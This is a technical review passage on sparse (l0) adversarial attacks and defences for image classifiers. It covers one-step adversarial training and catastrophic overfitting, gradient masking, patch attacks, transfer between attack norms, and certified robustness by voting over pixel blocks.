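With a perfect training attack, training with 20 pixels would already address every 20-pixel attack on the training images. The gain from training with 120 pixels suggests that the 20-step attack often misses the pixels that matter and is more likely to include them when it can change more pixels.

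Two smaller choices also helped. Choosing randomly between the two value updates for each batch of images gave 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 51.5% for switching every five epochs and 41.5% and 39.4% for always using one or the other. Waiting ten steps instead of three before a restart raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts leave the attack little time to improve on any one choice of pixels.

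The attack also stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. This saves time and keeps the attack from driving the loss, and with it the training gradients, to extreme values. Zhong, Huang and Liu tested 20-step sAT without this rule in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (2025). At a training budget of 40 pixels the network lost its robustness to sAA, and at 120 pixels training diverged. Many attack steps alone are therefore not enough to make sparse training stable.

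### What goes wrong with a single step

Training with a 20-step attack is slow. On one GPU, sTRADES took 5.5 hours on CIFAR-10 and 359 hours on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Reducing the attack to one step lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.7% to 31.0%. One-step sAT produced the network from the first section that sAA fooled on every image. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but has almost no robustness to stronger ones.

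When one-step training against dense attacks fails in the same way, within a few batches the network becomes perfectly robust to one-step attacks and loses all robustness to multi-step ones. Zhong and colleagues saw no such sudden switch with sparse attacks, but clean accuracy fluctuated widely throughout training, even in the final phase. Starting the sparse attack from a random perturbation, which helps against dense attacks, did not prevent the failure.

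They also tried eight remedies designed for dense attacks, searching thoroughly for the best settings for each. Four of them, including GradAlign, which aligns the gradients at clean and attacked images, had 0.0% robust accuracy under sAA. A fifth reached 0.1%, Free-AT reached 8.9% and Fast-BAT reached 14.1%. Only NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, came close to 20-step training, with 51.9%.

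Many of these remedies fail because they address the size of the perturbation. In dense catastrophic overfitting, the network resists the full one-step perturbation but fails when the attacker takes a shorter step in the same direction. To look for this pattern in one-step sAT, Zhong and colleagues applied only a fraction of each one-step sparse perturbation:

| Training budget | Clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Full | sAA |
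|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 pixels | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 pixels | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

They conclude that interpolation finds no successful attacks. This is slightly too strong, since a perturbation at 20% of full size lowered accuracy by six to eight percentage points. But sAA broke every image, so wrong magnitudes along these directions explain only a small part of the failure.

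The remaining evidence points to the locations of the perturbed pixels. When Zhong and colleagues compared one-step perturbations with those found by sAA, the two attacks had changed almost entirely different pixels. This evidence is weaker than the interpolation test, because two successful attacks may simply have found different sets of pixels that fool the network. Zhong and colleagues also made the comparison on networks trained with 20-step attacks, not the ones that had collapsed.

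A larger training budget increases the overlap, partly by chance, because 120 random pixels would include about 12% of any given set, compared with 2% for 20 random pixels. But in one-step sAT, the larger budget did not restore robustness, and a budget of 120 pixels reduced clean accuracy to 32.5%.

### A rougher training loss

The instability led Zhong and colleagues to study how the adversarial loss, the largest loss the attacker can achieve, depends on the network's parameters θ. Its gradient can jump when the attacker's best choice changes. Suppose changing pixel A gives a loss of 1 + θ and changing pixel B gives 1 − θ. The attacker chooses B when θ is negative and A when it is positive, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, although the loss from each pixel is smooth.

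Their theorem limits the size of such jumps. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for parameters θ₁ and θ₂. If the network's outputs and their gradients change at bounded rates, then

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ a‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + b‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4c

Here L is the adversarial loss, a limits how fast the gradients of the outputs change with the parameters, b limits how fast those gradients change with the input, and c limits how fast the outputs themselves change with the parameters. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the first term vanishes but the second may not, because the worst perturbation may move to entirely different pixels.

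Zhong and colleagues argue that this distance can be much larger for sparse attacks than for the others. Their figures for l1 and l2 attacks in the l1 norm, 24 and 1, are too low. The correct maximum distances on CIFAR-10 are:

| Attack | Size | Largest distance, l1 norm | Largest distance, l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 |
| l0 | 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 |
| l1 | 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
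| l2 | 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |
| l-infinity | 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |

At the usual training budget of 120 pixels, the sparse attack has the largest distance in both norms. However, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the gradient jumps more under sparse attacks. The term 4c is an artefact of the proof, since it remains even when the attacker can change nothing and the loss is smooth.

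Measurements support the claim more directly. Zhong and colleagues estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Large eigenvalues mean that the loss curves sharply. The eigenvalues were larger for l0 training than for l1, l2 or l-infinity training, even when the sparse attacker could change only one pixel, and they grew as the attacker was allowed to change more pixels. The theorem does not explain the one-pixel result, because one-pixel perturbations cannot be as far apart as l1 or l-infinity perturbations can.

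They also compared the parameter gradients that one-step and multi-step attacks produce. The average distance between the two was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and between 0.0004 and 0.0009 for dense attacks. One-step dense attacks therefore give nearly the same training signal as multi-step ones.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the norm, because the training methods also differed. The l0 networks were trained with plain one-step sAT and were the only ones to suffer catastrophic overfitting, while the l-infinity network was trained with GradAlign, which is designed to prevent it. Some of the measured roughness may therefore be a consequence of the overfitting rather than its cause. A better test of whether roughness causes catastrophic overfitting is to smooth the loss and see whether that prevents it.

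### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. The first is to replace the hard label, which puts all its weight on the correct class, with a soft label that spreads some weight over the others. They prove that this lowers an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The second is to mix the clean and adversarial losses:

(1 − α) · clean loss + α · adversarial loss

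The clean loss does not depend on the attacker's choice, so the mixture multiplies any jump in the adversarial gradient by α. They use α = 0.75, which reduces the jumps by only a quarter.

The soft labels come from an existing method, self-adaptive training. From the middle of training onwards, it updates each image's target to 90% of the old target plus 10% of the network's current prediction, and gives less weight to images whose targets are uncertain. sTRADES uses both kinds of smoothing, because it includes a clean loss and uses the network's output on the clean image as a soft target for the attacked one. N-FGSM, a further addition, changes random pixels before the attack, up to twice as many as the attack may change.

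With one attack step, the combinations gave these robust accuracies under sAA at k = 20:

| Training loss | Alone | With random noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from soft labels. Mixing the losses without them barely helps, and adding the mixture to self-adaptive labels gains only one point. The type of soft label also matters. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small weight throughout training, ended at 0.0%, even though the theorem about soft labels applies to it. The benefit of self-adaptive labels must therefore depend on something the theorem does not describe, probably that their targets follow the network's own predictions.

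The best combination, Fast-LS-l0, uses one-step sTRADES with self-adaptive labels and random noise. It reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 0.8 hours of training, compared with 61.7% in 5.5 hours for plain 20-step sTRADES, but its clean accuracy was lower (82.5% compared with 89.8%). Adding the same labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES gave 65.5% robust accuracy, so the extra steps still added 2.5 points. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.7 points for both methods.

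Smoothing also made the training budget much less important. Increasing the budget from 20 to 120 pixels raised Fast-LS-l0 only from 61.4% to 63.0%, whereas it had raised 20-step sTRADES from 34.0% to 61.7%. The random noise may partly explain this, because it exposes the network to extra changed pixels during training.

The comparison with 20-step training varies by dataset:

| Dataset and test budget | 20-step sTRADES | 20-step sTRADES with labels and noise | Fast-LS-l0 |
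|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 61.7% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 50.2% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 75.8% | 77.8% | 72.4% |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 12 pixels | 67.4% | 75.2% | 63.2% |

On traffic signs, one-step training remained 12 points behind the improved 20-step version. The ImageNet-100 and traffic-sign results come from only 500 test images each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. One-step training on ImageNet-100 took 44 hours instead of about 360.

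Results depend on the network's architecture as well as the training method. On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-l0 reached 78.6% with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network, and 58.9% with Swin-T, a transformer. Both networks scored below 1% with plain one-step sAT.

The same techniques also help one-step training against dense attacks, but only by about three or four percentage points: from 45.4% to 49.2% for l1, from 60.2% to 63.1% for l2 and from 39.4% to 42.4% for l-infinity. Those networks had not collapsed without smoothing, whereas one-step training against sparse attacks fails without it.

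### The gap between training and test images

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure to generalise to other attacks, which makes R̂ − R̂_A large in the notation of the first section. When robust overfitting occurs, the network fails to generalise to new data. As training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images, so R − R̂ grows.

Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020 for dense attacks. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) shows a typical case under l-infinity attack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs and began to fall when the learning rate first dropped, while the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images grew throughout. The gap was also larger for larger attacks. According to *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), weight decay and simple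 data augmentation do not eliminate robust overfitting. The gap also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues found only a small one on MNIST, where l-infinity training reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images.

Testing a network on its training images with a strong attack can distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, as Croce and Hein note in *Mind the box* (2021), robustness to a stronger attack drops abruptly on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, it stays high on the training images. Croce and Hein plot robustness on both sets of images for l1 training. One of their networks overfitted catastrophically even though its training attack took ten steps, but training with a better ten-step attack prevented this.

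There is no known published measurement of this kind for l0 training. Zhong and colleagues plot training and test accuracy together, but they measure training accuracy under one-step sPGD and test accuracy under sAA. For two of the three networks, the budgets also differ. The wide gap between the curves therefore reflects both the weakness of the training attack and any failure to generalise to new images.

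Robust overfitting could still affect the 20-step results. Training on CIFAR-10 continues for 75 epochs after the first drop in the learning rate, which is when robust accuracy against dense attacks often starts to fall. Self-adaptive labels and random noise raised the robust accuracy of 20-step sAT from 36.2% to 61.0%, even though stopping the attack early had already prevented a complete collapse. Researchers working on dense attacks use soft labels and mixed losses mainly to reduce robust overfitting. The 25-point gain could come from a smoother loss that makes training more effective, from better generalisation to new images, or from both.

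Measuring robust accuracy on the training images under sAA would help distinguish between these explanations. Zhong and Liu report that sAA took 148 minutes for 1,000 images on an older GPU, so testing 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images would take only about five hours. With these samples, a gap of ten percentage points would be much larger than sampling error.

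## Robustness to attacks not used in training

The robust accuracies in the previous section come from sAA, which combines sPGD, the attack used in training, with Sparse-RS, an attack not used in training. Separate results for each attack show how much of a network's robustness depends on the training attack. An attacker may also change pixels in a different pattern, change more of them, or make small changes to the whole image.

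### Other attacks with the same budget

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced PGD0, a gradient-based attack, and trained networks against it. Zhong and Liu repeated this training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network at k = 20. It was 56.0% accurate under PGD0, 9.9% under sPGD and 2.4% under sAA. sPGD is a newer and stronger attack that also uses gradients, so its success shows that the network's gradients were still informative and that PGD0 was too weak to find many of the perturbations that fool the network.

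sAT and sTRADES networks fail differently, because no gradient-based attack does much damage to them. Zhong and Liu tried five, including PGD0 and both versions of sPGD. The sTRADES network's accuracy stayed between 81.7% and 88.3%, not far below its clean accuracy of 89.8%. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 61.8%. The sAT network was at least 75.3% accurate under all five gradient-based attacks but only 36.2% accurate under Sparse-RS.

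A large gap of this kind is a sign of gradient masking. sPGD may fail because no harmful change exists, or because the network's gradients point towards harmless pixels. The training loss is low in both cases, so training against sPGD doesn't favour robustness over masking. Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the non-convex l0 ball, because projecting onto it moves the attack away from the gradient direction. But the ball has the same shape for every network, and sPGD is stronger than Sparse-RS on networks trained against l1 or l2 attacks. For example, it reduced one l1-trained network's accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 25.0% for Sparse-RS. Training against sPGD is therefore a likelier cause of the large gaps. It can't be the only cause of masking, since l∞-trained networks show a mild form of it, with accuracy about three points lower under Sparse-RS than under sPGD in one case.

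*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers more direct evidence by measuring how often gradient-guided pixel changes improve an attack, compared with random ones. Late in the search, gradient-guided changes improved the attack 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as random changes on nine networks trained against dense attacks. On the sAT and sTRADES networks they did so only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often, so an attacker did better by choosing changes at random.

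Loss smoothing narrows the gap. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at k = 20 of adding self-adaptive labels and random noise, using the stronger version of sPGD for each network:

| Training method | Clean | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sAT with labels and noise | 80.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
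| sTRADES with labels and noise | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 (one step) | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

With smoothing, sAT's accuracy under sPGD hardly changes, but its accuracy under Sparse-RS, which was not used in training, rises by 25 points. Its clean accuracy falls by 3.7 points. For sTRADES, the gap between accuracy under the two attacks shrinks from 20 points to 6, but about two-thirds of that reduction comes from lower accuracy under sPGD. Smoothing lowers this network's clean accuracy by 7.6 points and raises its accuracy under sAA by only 3.8. The trade-off looks better if we count only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. The share of these that it still classifies correctly under sAA rises from 69% to 80% for sTRADES and from 43% to 75% for sAT.

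Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets. On traffic signs at k = 12, sAT was 96.0% accurate under sPGD and 43.2% under Sparse-RS. Smoothing raised accuracy under Sparse-RS to 77.8% without lowering clean accuracy, but a gap of almost 18 points between the two attacks remained. On ImageNet-100 at k = 200, smoothing reduced sAT's gap from 16 points to 4.

A small gap on large images is weaker evidence against masking, because random search has many more pixels to choose from. For example, the traffic sign images in the test above measured 32 by 32 pixels. Zhong and Liu had earlier tested sAT on the same kind of images at 224 by 224 pixels with k = 600. Both budgets are about 1.2% of the pixels, but accuracy under Sparse-RS was 88.4% on the large images and 43.2% on the small ones. The networks and training budgets also differed, so the weaker search may not explain all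 of the difference.

Even on small images, sAA misses some successful attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a new attack, which combines random search with gradient information, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At k = 20, the sTRADES network's accuracy was 61.3% under sAA and 58.0% under the new attack. For sAT the difference was smaller, 35.2% against 34.8%, but the two attacks broke partly different images. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, accuracy falls to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES. The paper didn't test the smoothed networks, so it's unknown how much of their advantage would remain under the new attack.

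### Patches and rows

Zhong and Liu also used versions of sPGD and Sparse-RS that change whole rows or square patches. They compared networks trained on scattered pixels with networks trained on the shape used in the test. The CIFAR-10 networks used sTRADES and the ImageNet-100 networks used sAT:

| Images and changed region | Most pixels changed | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
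|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 53.9% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 14.6% | 39.6% |

Some robustness carries over, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less than 2% accurate in each of these tests. But training on the same perturbation shape used in the test always gave higher accuracy, by 11 to 29 percentage points. Zhong and Liu conclude that adversarially trained networks have trouble with types of perturbation not used in training.

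That reading fits the rows and the 5×5 patch, which exceed the scattered-pixel budgets of 20 and 200, but the other patches stay within them. Two 3×3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 is allowed to make any such change. The sTRADES network's robust accuracy at k = 20 is therefore no higher than the 46.7% it reached against patches, although it was 61.7% accurate under sAA. The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100, where the sAT network was 61.2% accurate under sAA with 200 scattered pixels but 10.0% accurate against two patches covering at most 200 pixels. The search over scattered pixels therefore missed successful perturbations for about half of the images.

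Zhong and Liu do not draw this comparison, which assumes that the same networks appear in both sets of tests. The matching clean accuracies (89.8% and 86.2% in both sets) suggest that they do. The comparison implies that the networks were never robust to the whole l0 ball and that the standard test did not reveal this. Much of their apparent failure on patches is therefore not a failure to generalise beyond the ball.

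The size of the search space helps explain how sAA could miss so much. Two 3×3 patches can be placed on a CIFAR-10 image in about 400,000 ways, compared with 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels. On ImageNet-100, there are about 10⁹ pairs of patches and 10⁵⁶⁵ sets of 200 pixels. A patch attack considers only a tiny fraction of the possible pixel sets, so it can search them much more thoroughly. Neighbouring pixels may also be especially effective together because convolutional filters combine them.

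The problem probably also affects the ImageNet-100 accuracies of 72% to 78% for sTRADES and the smoothed networks, which come from the same kind of test with scattered pixels. There appear to be no published patch tests for those networks. Running one would take little effort and would help show whether smoothing produces real robustness at large budgets.

Networks trained against one patch attack can also fail against another. LOAP is an earlier attack that optimises the position of a patch. A network trained against it on ImageNet-100 was 72.4% accurate under LOAP with 10×10 patches but 0.0% accurate under the patch version of sAA. LOAP is sometimes the stronger attack. With a 14×14 patch, it lowered the accuracy of the network trained against scattered-pixel perturbations to 10.2%, compared with 14.6% under sAA.

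An attacker may also change single colour channels instead of whole pixels. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with Fast-LS-l0 for this case and tested it with a budget of 60 coordinates. Accuracy was 73.5% under the stronger version of sPGD, 64.2% under σ-zero (another gradient-based attack) and 58.3% under sAA. On the Fast-LS-l0 network for whole pixels, however, σ-zero had been weaker than sPGD. The random search in sAA could only change 20 whole pixels, so it covered a small part of the changes allowed to the attacker.

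### Larger budgets and networks trained on dense attacks

Most publicly available robust networks have been through training against dense attacks, and Zhong and Liu tested ten of these under sAA. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Clean | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 network) | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
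| l∞, size 8/255 (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, size 0.5 (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1, size 12 (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| l0, sAT (one per budget) | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| l0, sTRADES (one per budget) | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 pixels removes about three-quarters of the l∞-trained networks' accuracy and a little over 60% of the l1-trained networks'. Zhong and Liu trained a new sAT and sTRADES network for each budget, so those rows don't show how one network's accuracy changes as the budget grows. Training separate networks may also explain why sAT loses 20 points between k = 10 and k = 15 but hardly any between 15 and 20, since they describe sAT's training as relatively unstable. In another experiment, they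 attacked fixed networks with up to 50 pixels and report that both sPGD and Sparse-RS eventually succeed on almost every image.

Among the networks trained on dense attacks, those trained on l1 attacks transfer best to sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu give two reasons: the l1 norm is the closest convex substitute for counting changes, and l1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse. The second reason is doubtful because Shirian and colleagues found that l1 attacks on ordinary networks rarely need large changes to single coordinates. Their results varied more for adversarially trained networks, so the l1 attacks in these training runs could still have been sparse.

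Another possible explanation is that, at these attack sizes, only l1 training includes full pixel changes. Changing a colour pixel from black to white has an l1 length of 3, so an l1 attack of size 12 can do this to four pixels. The same change has an l2 length of 1.7, so an l2 attack of size 0.5 cannot do it to even one pixel. An l∞ attack of size 8/255 can change each pixel only slightly. The linear formula is consistent with this explanation, since resisting l1 attacks requires keeping the largest weight small, which also limits the damage from each changed pixel.

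Croce and Hein (2019) found that l2 training partly reduced the success of sparse attacks, while both l2 and l∞ training helped against sparse attacks that also had to be hard to see. These attacks can make only small changes to each pixel, which makes them more similar to the dense attacks used in l2 and l∞ training.

The groups in the table also differ in more than the norm. Several of the l∞ and l2 networks used generated training images or a much larger architecture. Two training methods were each used with both norms on the same architecture, which allows a fairer comparison. At k = 20, a ResNet-18 trained with one method was 6.7% accurate after l∞ training and 4.9% after l2 training. A WideResNet trained with the other method was 5.9% accurate after l∞ training and 10.2% after l2 training. At k = 10, the l2 version was better in both cases, so l2 training has a clear advantage over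 l∞ training only at the smaller budget.

The advantage of l1 training is harder to attribute to other differences between the networks. Both l1-trained networks used a small architecture, and they had the lowest clean accuracy of any group trained on dense attacks. Of the images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, 6–8% are still classified correctly under 20-pixel attacks after l∞ training, 5–15% after l2 training and 21–22% after l1 training. However, the attack sizes used in training follow convention and were not matched for difficulty, so a larger l2 attack might have produced more robustness to sparse changes. The networks trained on sparse attacks also used softplus, a smoother function, in place of ReLU, which could account for part of their lead.

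On CIFAR-100 at k = 10 the order was the same, with accuracies of 6–12% after l∞ training, 17–19% after l1 training, 41.6% for sAT and 50.2% for sTRADES. There is less evidence from ImageNet, and it is less favourable to l∞ training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran sAA on an ordinary ResNet-50 and two l∞-trained ones. At k = 20 l∞ training made little difference, with accuracies of 17.6% for the ordinary network and 16.9% and 19.1% for the l∞-trained ones. At k = 50 it helped slightly, with 7.6% for both l∞-trained networks and 2.6% for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, l∞ training raised accuracy at k = 10 from almost nothing to more than 22%. Robust accuracy also counts images that are misclassified without an attack as errors. l∞ training usually increases these errors, which may hide some of its benefit on ImageNet.

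Architecture mattered more than training in this comparison. An l∞-trained transformer, XCiT-S12, was 46.1% accurate on ImageNet at k = 20 and 28.4% at k = 50. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture was only slightly more accurate than other l∞-trained networks, at 8.9% compared with 5.2–7.6%. The two tests are not equally severe, because twenty pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.04% of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

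The ImageNet tests included no networks trained against l1, l2 or sparse attacks. On ImageNet-100, Zhong and Liu compared an l1-trained network with sAT at k = 200 and reported a large lead for sAT. They ran patch attacks only on the sAT network, so masking could explain part of this lead.

### Dense attacks on networks trained on sparse ones

There appears to be no published test of sAT or sTRADES networks under l2 or l∞ attacks, though one would be easy to run because standard collections of these attacks are freely available. The linear formula predicts that the networks would do badly under l∞ attacks, because resisting sparse changes requires many small weights, and an l∞ attack can exploit all of them at once. Results for l1 training support this prediction. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found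 that l1-trained networks were fairly robust to l2 attacks but not to l∞ attacks, and that l∞-trained networks had little robustness to l1 attacks.

Theory offers little help in either direction. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves guarantees for l2 attacks and extends them to l1 and l∞ attacks by converting between norms, which loses a factor of up to √d in the attack size. It notes that this gives no guarantee for sparse attacks, even with one changed coordinate, because that change can have any l2 length. If coordinates stay between 0 and 1, the conversion is possible but very loose. Changing 20 colour pixels can have an l2 length of 7.7, about 15 times the size of the l2 attacks commonly used in training. Sparse attacks may still fail without the guarantee, since the attacks that defeat the network at that length may all be dense.

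### Training on several norms at once

If robustness to one kind of attack does not transfer to others, a developer can train on several kinds. Research on transfer began with dense attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes against 32 attacks of five types, including l1, l2 and l∞ attacks and elastic distortions. Robustness to one type often did not extend to the others, and training on elastic distortions sometimes made a network less robust to other types.

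Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train against attacks in several norms. Both attack each training image in every norm, but one trains only on the attack that raises the loss most, while the other trains on all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) instead uses a single attack that chooses, at each step, the norm whose update raises the loss most. Neither paper trained on l0 attacks.

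Croce and Hein showed in 2021 that a short period of extra training is enough to make a network trained against one type of dense attack robust to others. They started from a CIFAR-10 network trained against l∞ attacks, which was 48.1% accurate under l∞ attacks but only 7.7% accurate under l1 attacks. They trained it for three more epochs with a method that alternates between l1 and l∞ attacks. Accuracy under l1 attacks rose to 48.7%, while accuracy under l∞ attacks fell to 44.3%. The share of images classified correctly under all of the l1, l2 and l∞ attacks rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. Training on the worst of the three attacks gave the same 42.2% but took almost three times as long per epoch.

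The method trains on l1 and l∞ attacks but not l2 attacks, because robustness to the first two also gives robustness to the third. A linear classifier that withstands every change in two sets also withstands every change in the smallest convex set containing both. For l1 attacks of size up to 12 and l∞ attacks of size up to 8/255, this convex set contains all l2 changes of length up to 0.61, which exceeds the usual l2 attack size of 0.5.

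This argument implies much less robustness to sparse attacks. The same convex set allows four colour pixels to change fully from black to white, as the l1 attack already does, but not five. With k = 20, a sparse attack can change 20 pixels this way, giving an l1 length of 60, five times the limit. Training on the l1 and l∞ norms should therefore not be expected to protect against sparse attacks the way it does against l2 attacks. A developer would have to add a sparse attack to the training mixture, and there appear to be no published results for doing this with sPGD. The drop in l∞ accuracy above suggests that adding one would involve a trade-off, and the rough training loss of sparse attacks could make training harder.

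Croce and Hein describe a 2019 defence by Schott and colleagues that was designed to resist l0, l2 and l∞ attacks together. It assigns an image to the class whose generative model reproduces it best. The defence works only on MNIST, and a stronger gradient-free attack later reduced its measured robustness to sparse changes.

Duhme and colleagues trained networks on l_p attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. After this training, successful attacks with p close to 1 had to alter a larger share of the pixels, and in some cases almost the whole image. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. The evidence is indirect because they did not limit the number of pixels an attack could change. They also set the size of each attack so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. A more robust network would therefore face a larger attack,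 which would probably spread over more pixels anyway. A test that limits the number of changed pixels could settle whether these networks resist sparse attacks.

### Comparing networks by upper limits

Each of these robust accuracies is only an upper limit on true robustness, so a low score is much stronger evidence than a high one. The 2.4% for the PGD0-trained network shows that it is vulnerable, because sAA found a working perturbation for nearly every image. The sTRADES result shows only that sAA failed on 61.7% of images, and the patch attacks succeeded on many of these.

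A network can have a higher upper limit on robust accuracy than another without being more robust, particularly if gradient masking affects only one of them. At k = 20, sAT leads one of the l1-trained networks by 57 points under sPGD, by 19 under sAA and by 11 under Sparse-RS alone. sAA favours sAT in this comparison because two of sAA's three attacks rely on gradients, which are informative for the l1-trained network but misleading for sAT.

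The success rate of Sparse-RS, the remaining attack, was also still rising after 10,000 iterations, according to Zhong and Liu. Successful runs took an average of 1,643 iterations on the sTRADES network and 691 on an l∞-trained one, so a limit on iterations probably makes networks trained on sparse attacks look more robust than they are. Running every available attack, including patches that fit within the budget, would lower the upper limits on robust accuracy and make comparisons fairer. A lower limit would still require a proof that no permitted change to the input alters the network's answer.

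## Guarantees that cover every sparse attack within a budget

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget, including one not yet invented, can change a classifier's prediction on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right and has a certificate for. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Most certified classifiers for sparse attacks limit how much one changed pixel can affect the prediction.

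### Voting over blocks of pixels

The simplest method divides the coordinates into disjoint blocks, trains one classifier on each block and takes a vote. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) analysed this and several related methods in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*. Hanneke and Shaeiri also use a vote, but each of their classifiers uses every coordinate and is trained on different examples.

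Each coordinate belongs to only one block, so changing it can alter at most one vote. Suppose 51 classifiers vote 40 to 11 for the correct label. Each altered vote can switch from the correct label to the wrong one, which shrinks the lead of 29 by 2. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 26 to 25, so the prediction is still correct, but a fifteenth change could make it 25 to 26. In general, the prediction stays the same after k changes if the lead is greater than 2k. The size of each change doesn't matter, so the guarantee holds even if coordinates can take any real value.

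Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, call their version feature partition aggregation (FPA). They point out that it also protects against an attacker who changes the same coordinates throughout the training data, because each coordinate still reaches only one classifier. For images, they spread each block's pixels evenly across the picture, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 25 blocks by up to 15.6 percentage points over random blocks.

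They also replace the plain vote with a run-off. The two labels with the most votes enter a second round, where every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Classifiers that first chose a third label can then add to the winner's lead. The attacker has to change the result of the second round or push the correct label out of the top two, and the certificate uses whichever requires fewer changes. The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 12.3 points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

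The number of blocks controls a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. These are the CIFAR-10 results with the run-off:

| Blocks | Pixels per block (about) | Clean accuracy | Certified, k = 13 | Certified, k = 26 | Certified, k = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 45.5% | 38.4% | 25.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35.5% | 32.0% | 28.8% | 23.2% |

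With 25 blocks, 13 changes can overturn even a unanimous vote. More blocks allow larger certificates, but each classifier then sees fewer pixels. A single network that sees the whole image is 95.4% accurate without an attack.

Voting over blocks works only if the information about the label is redundant. Mesterharm and colleagues give the example of a label that is a conjunction of three features out of 1,000. A classifier given a random subset needs about 793 features for an even chance of including all three, so the features can't be split into many disjoint blocks of that size. Tabular data can also have little redundancy. On a weather dataset with 128 features, where a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C, FPA certified at least half of the test examples against changes to four features. Its clean accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 92.6% for a single model. Four features are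 3% of the total, whereas successful attacks in the *CaFA* experiments changed 15–30% of the features in other tables.

### Randomised ablation

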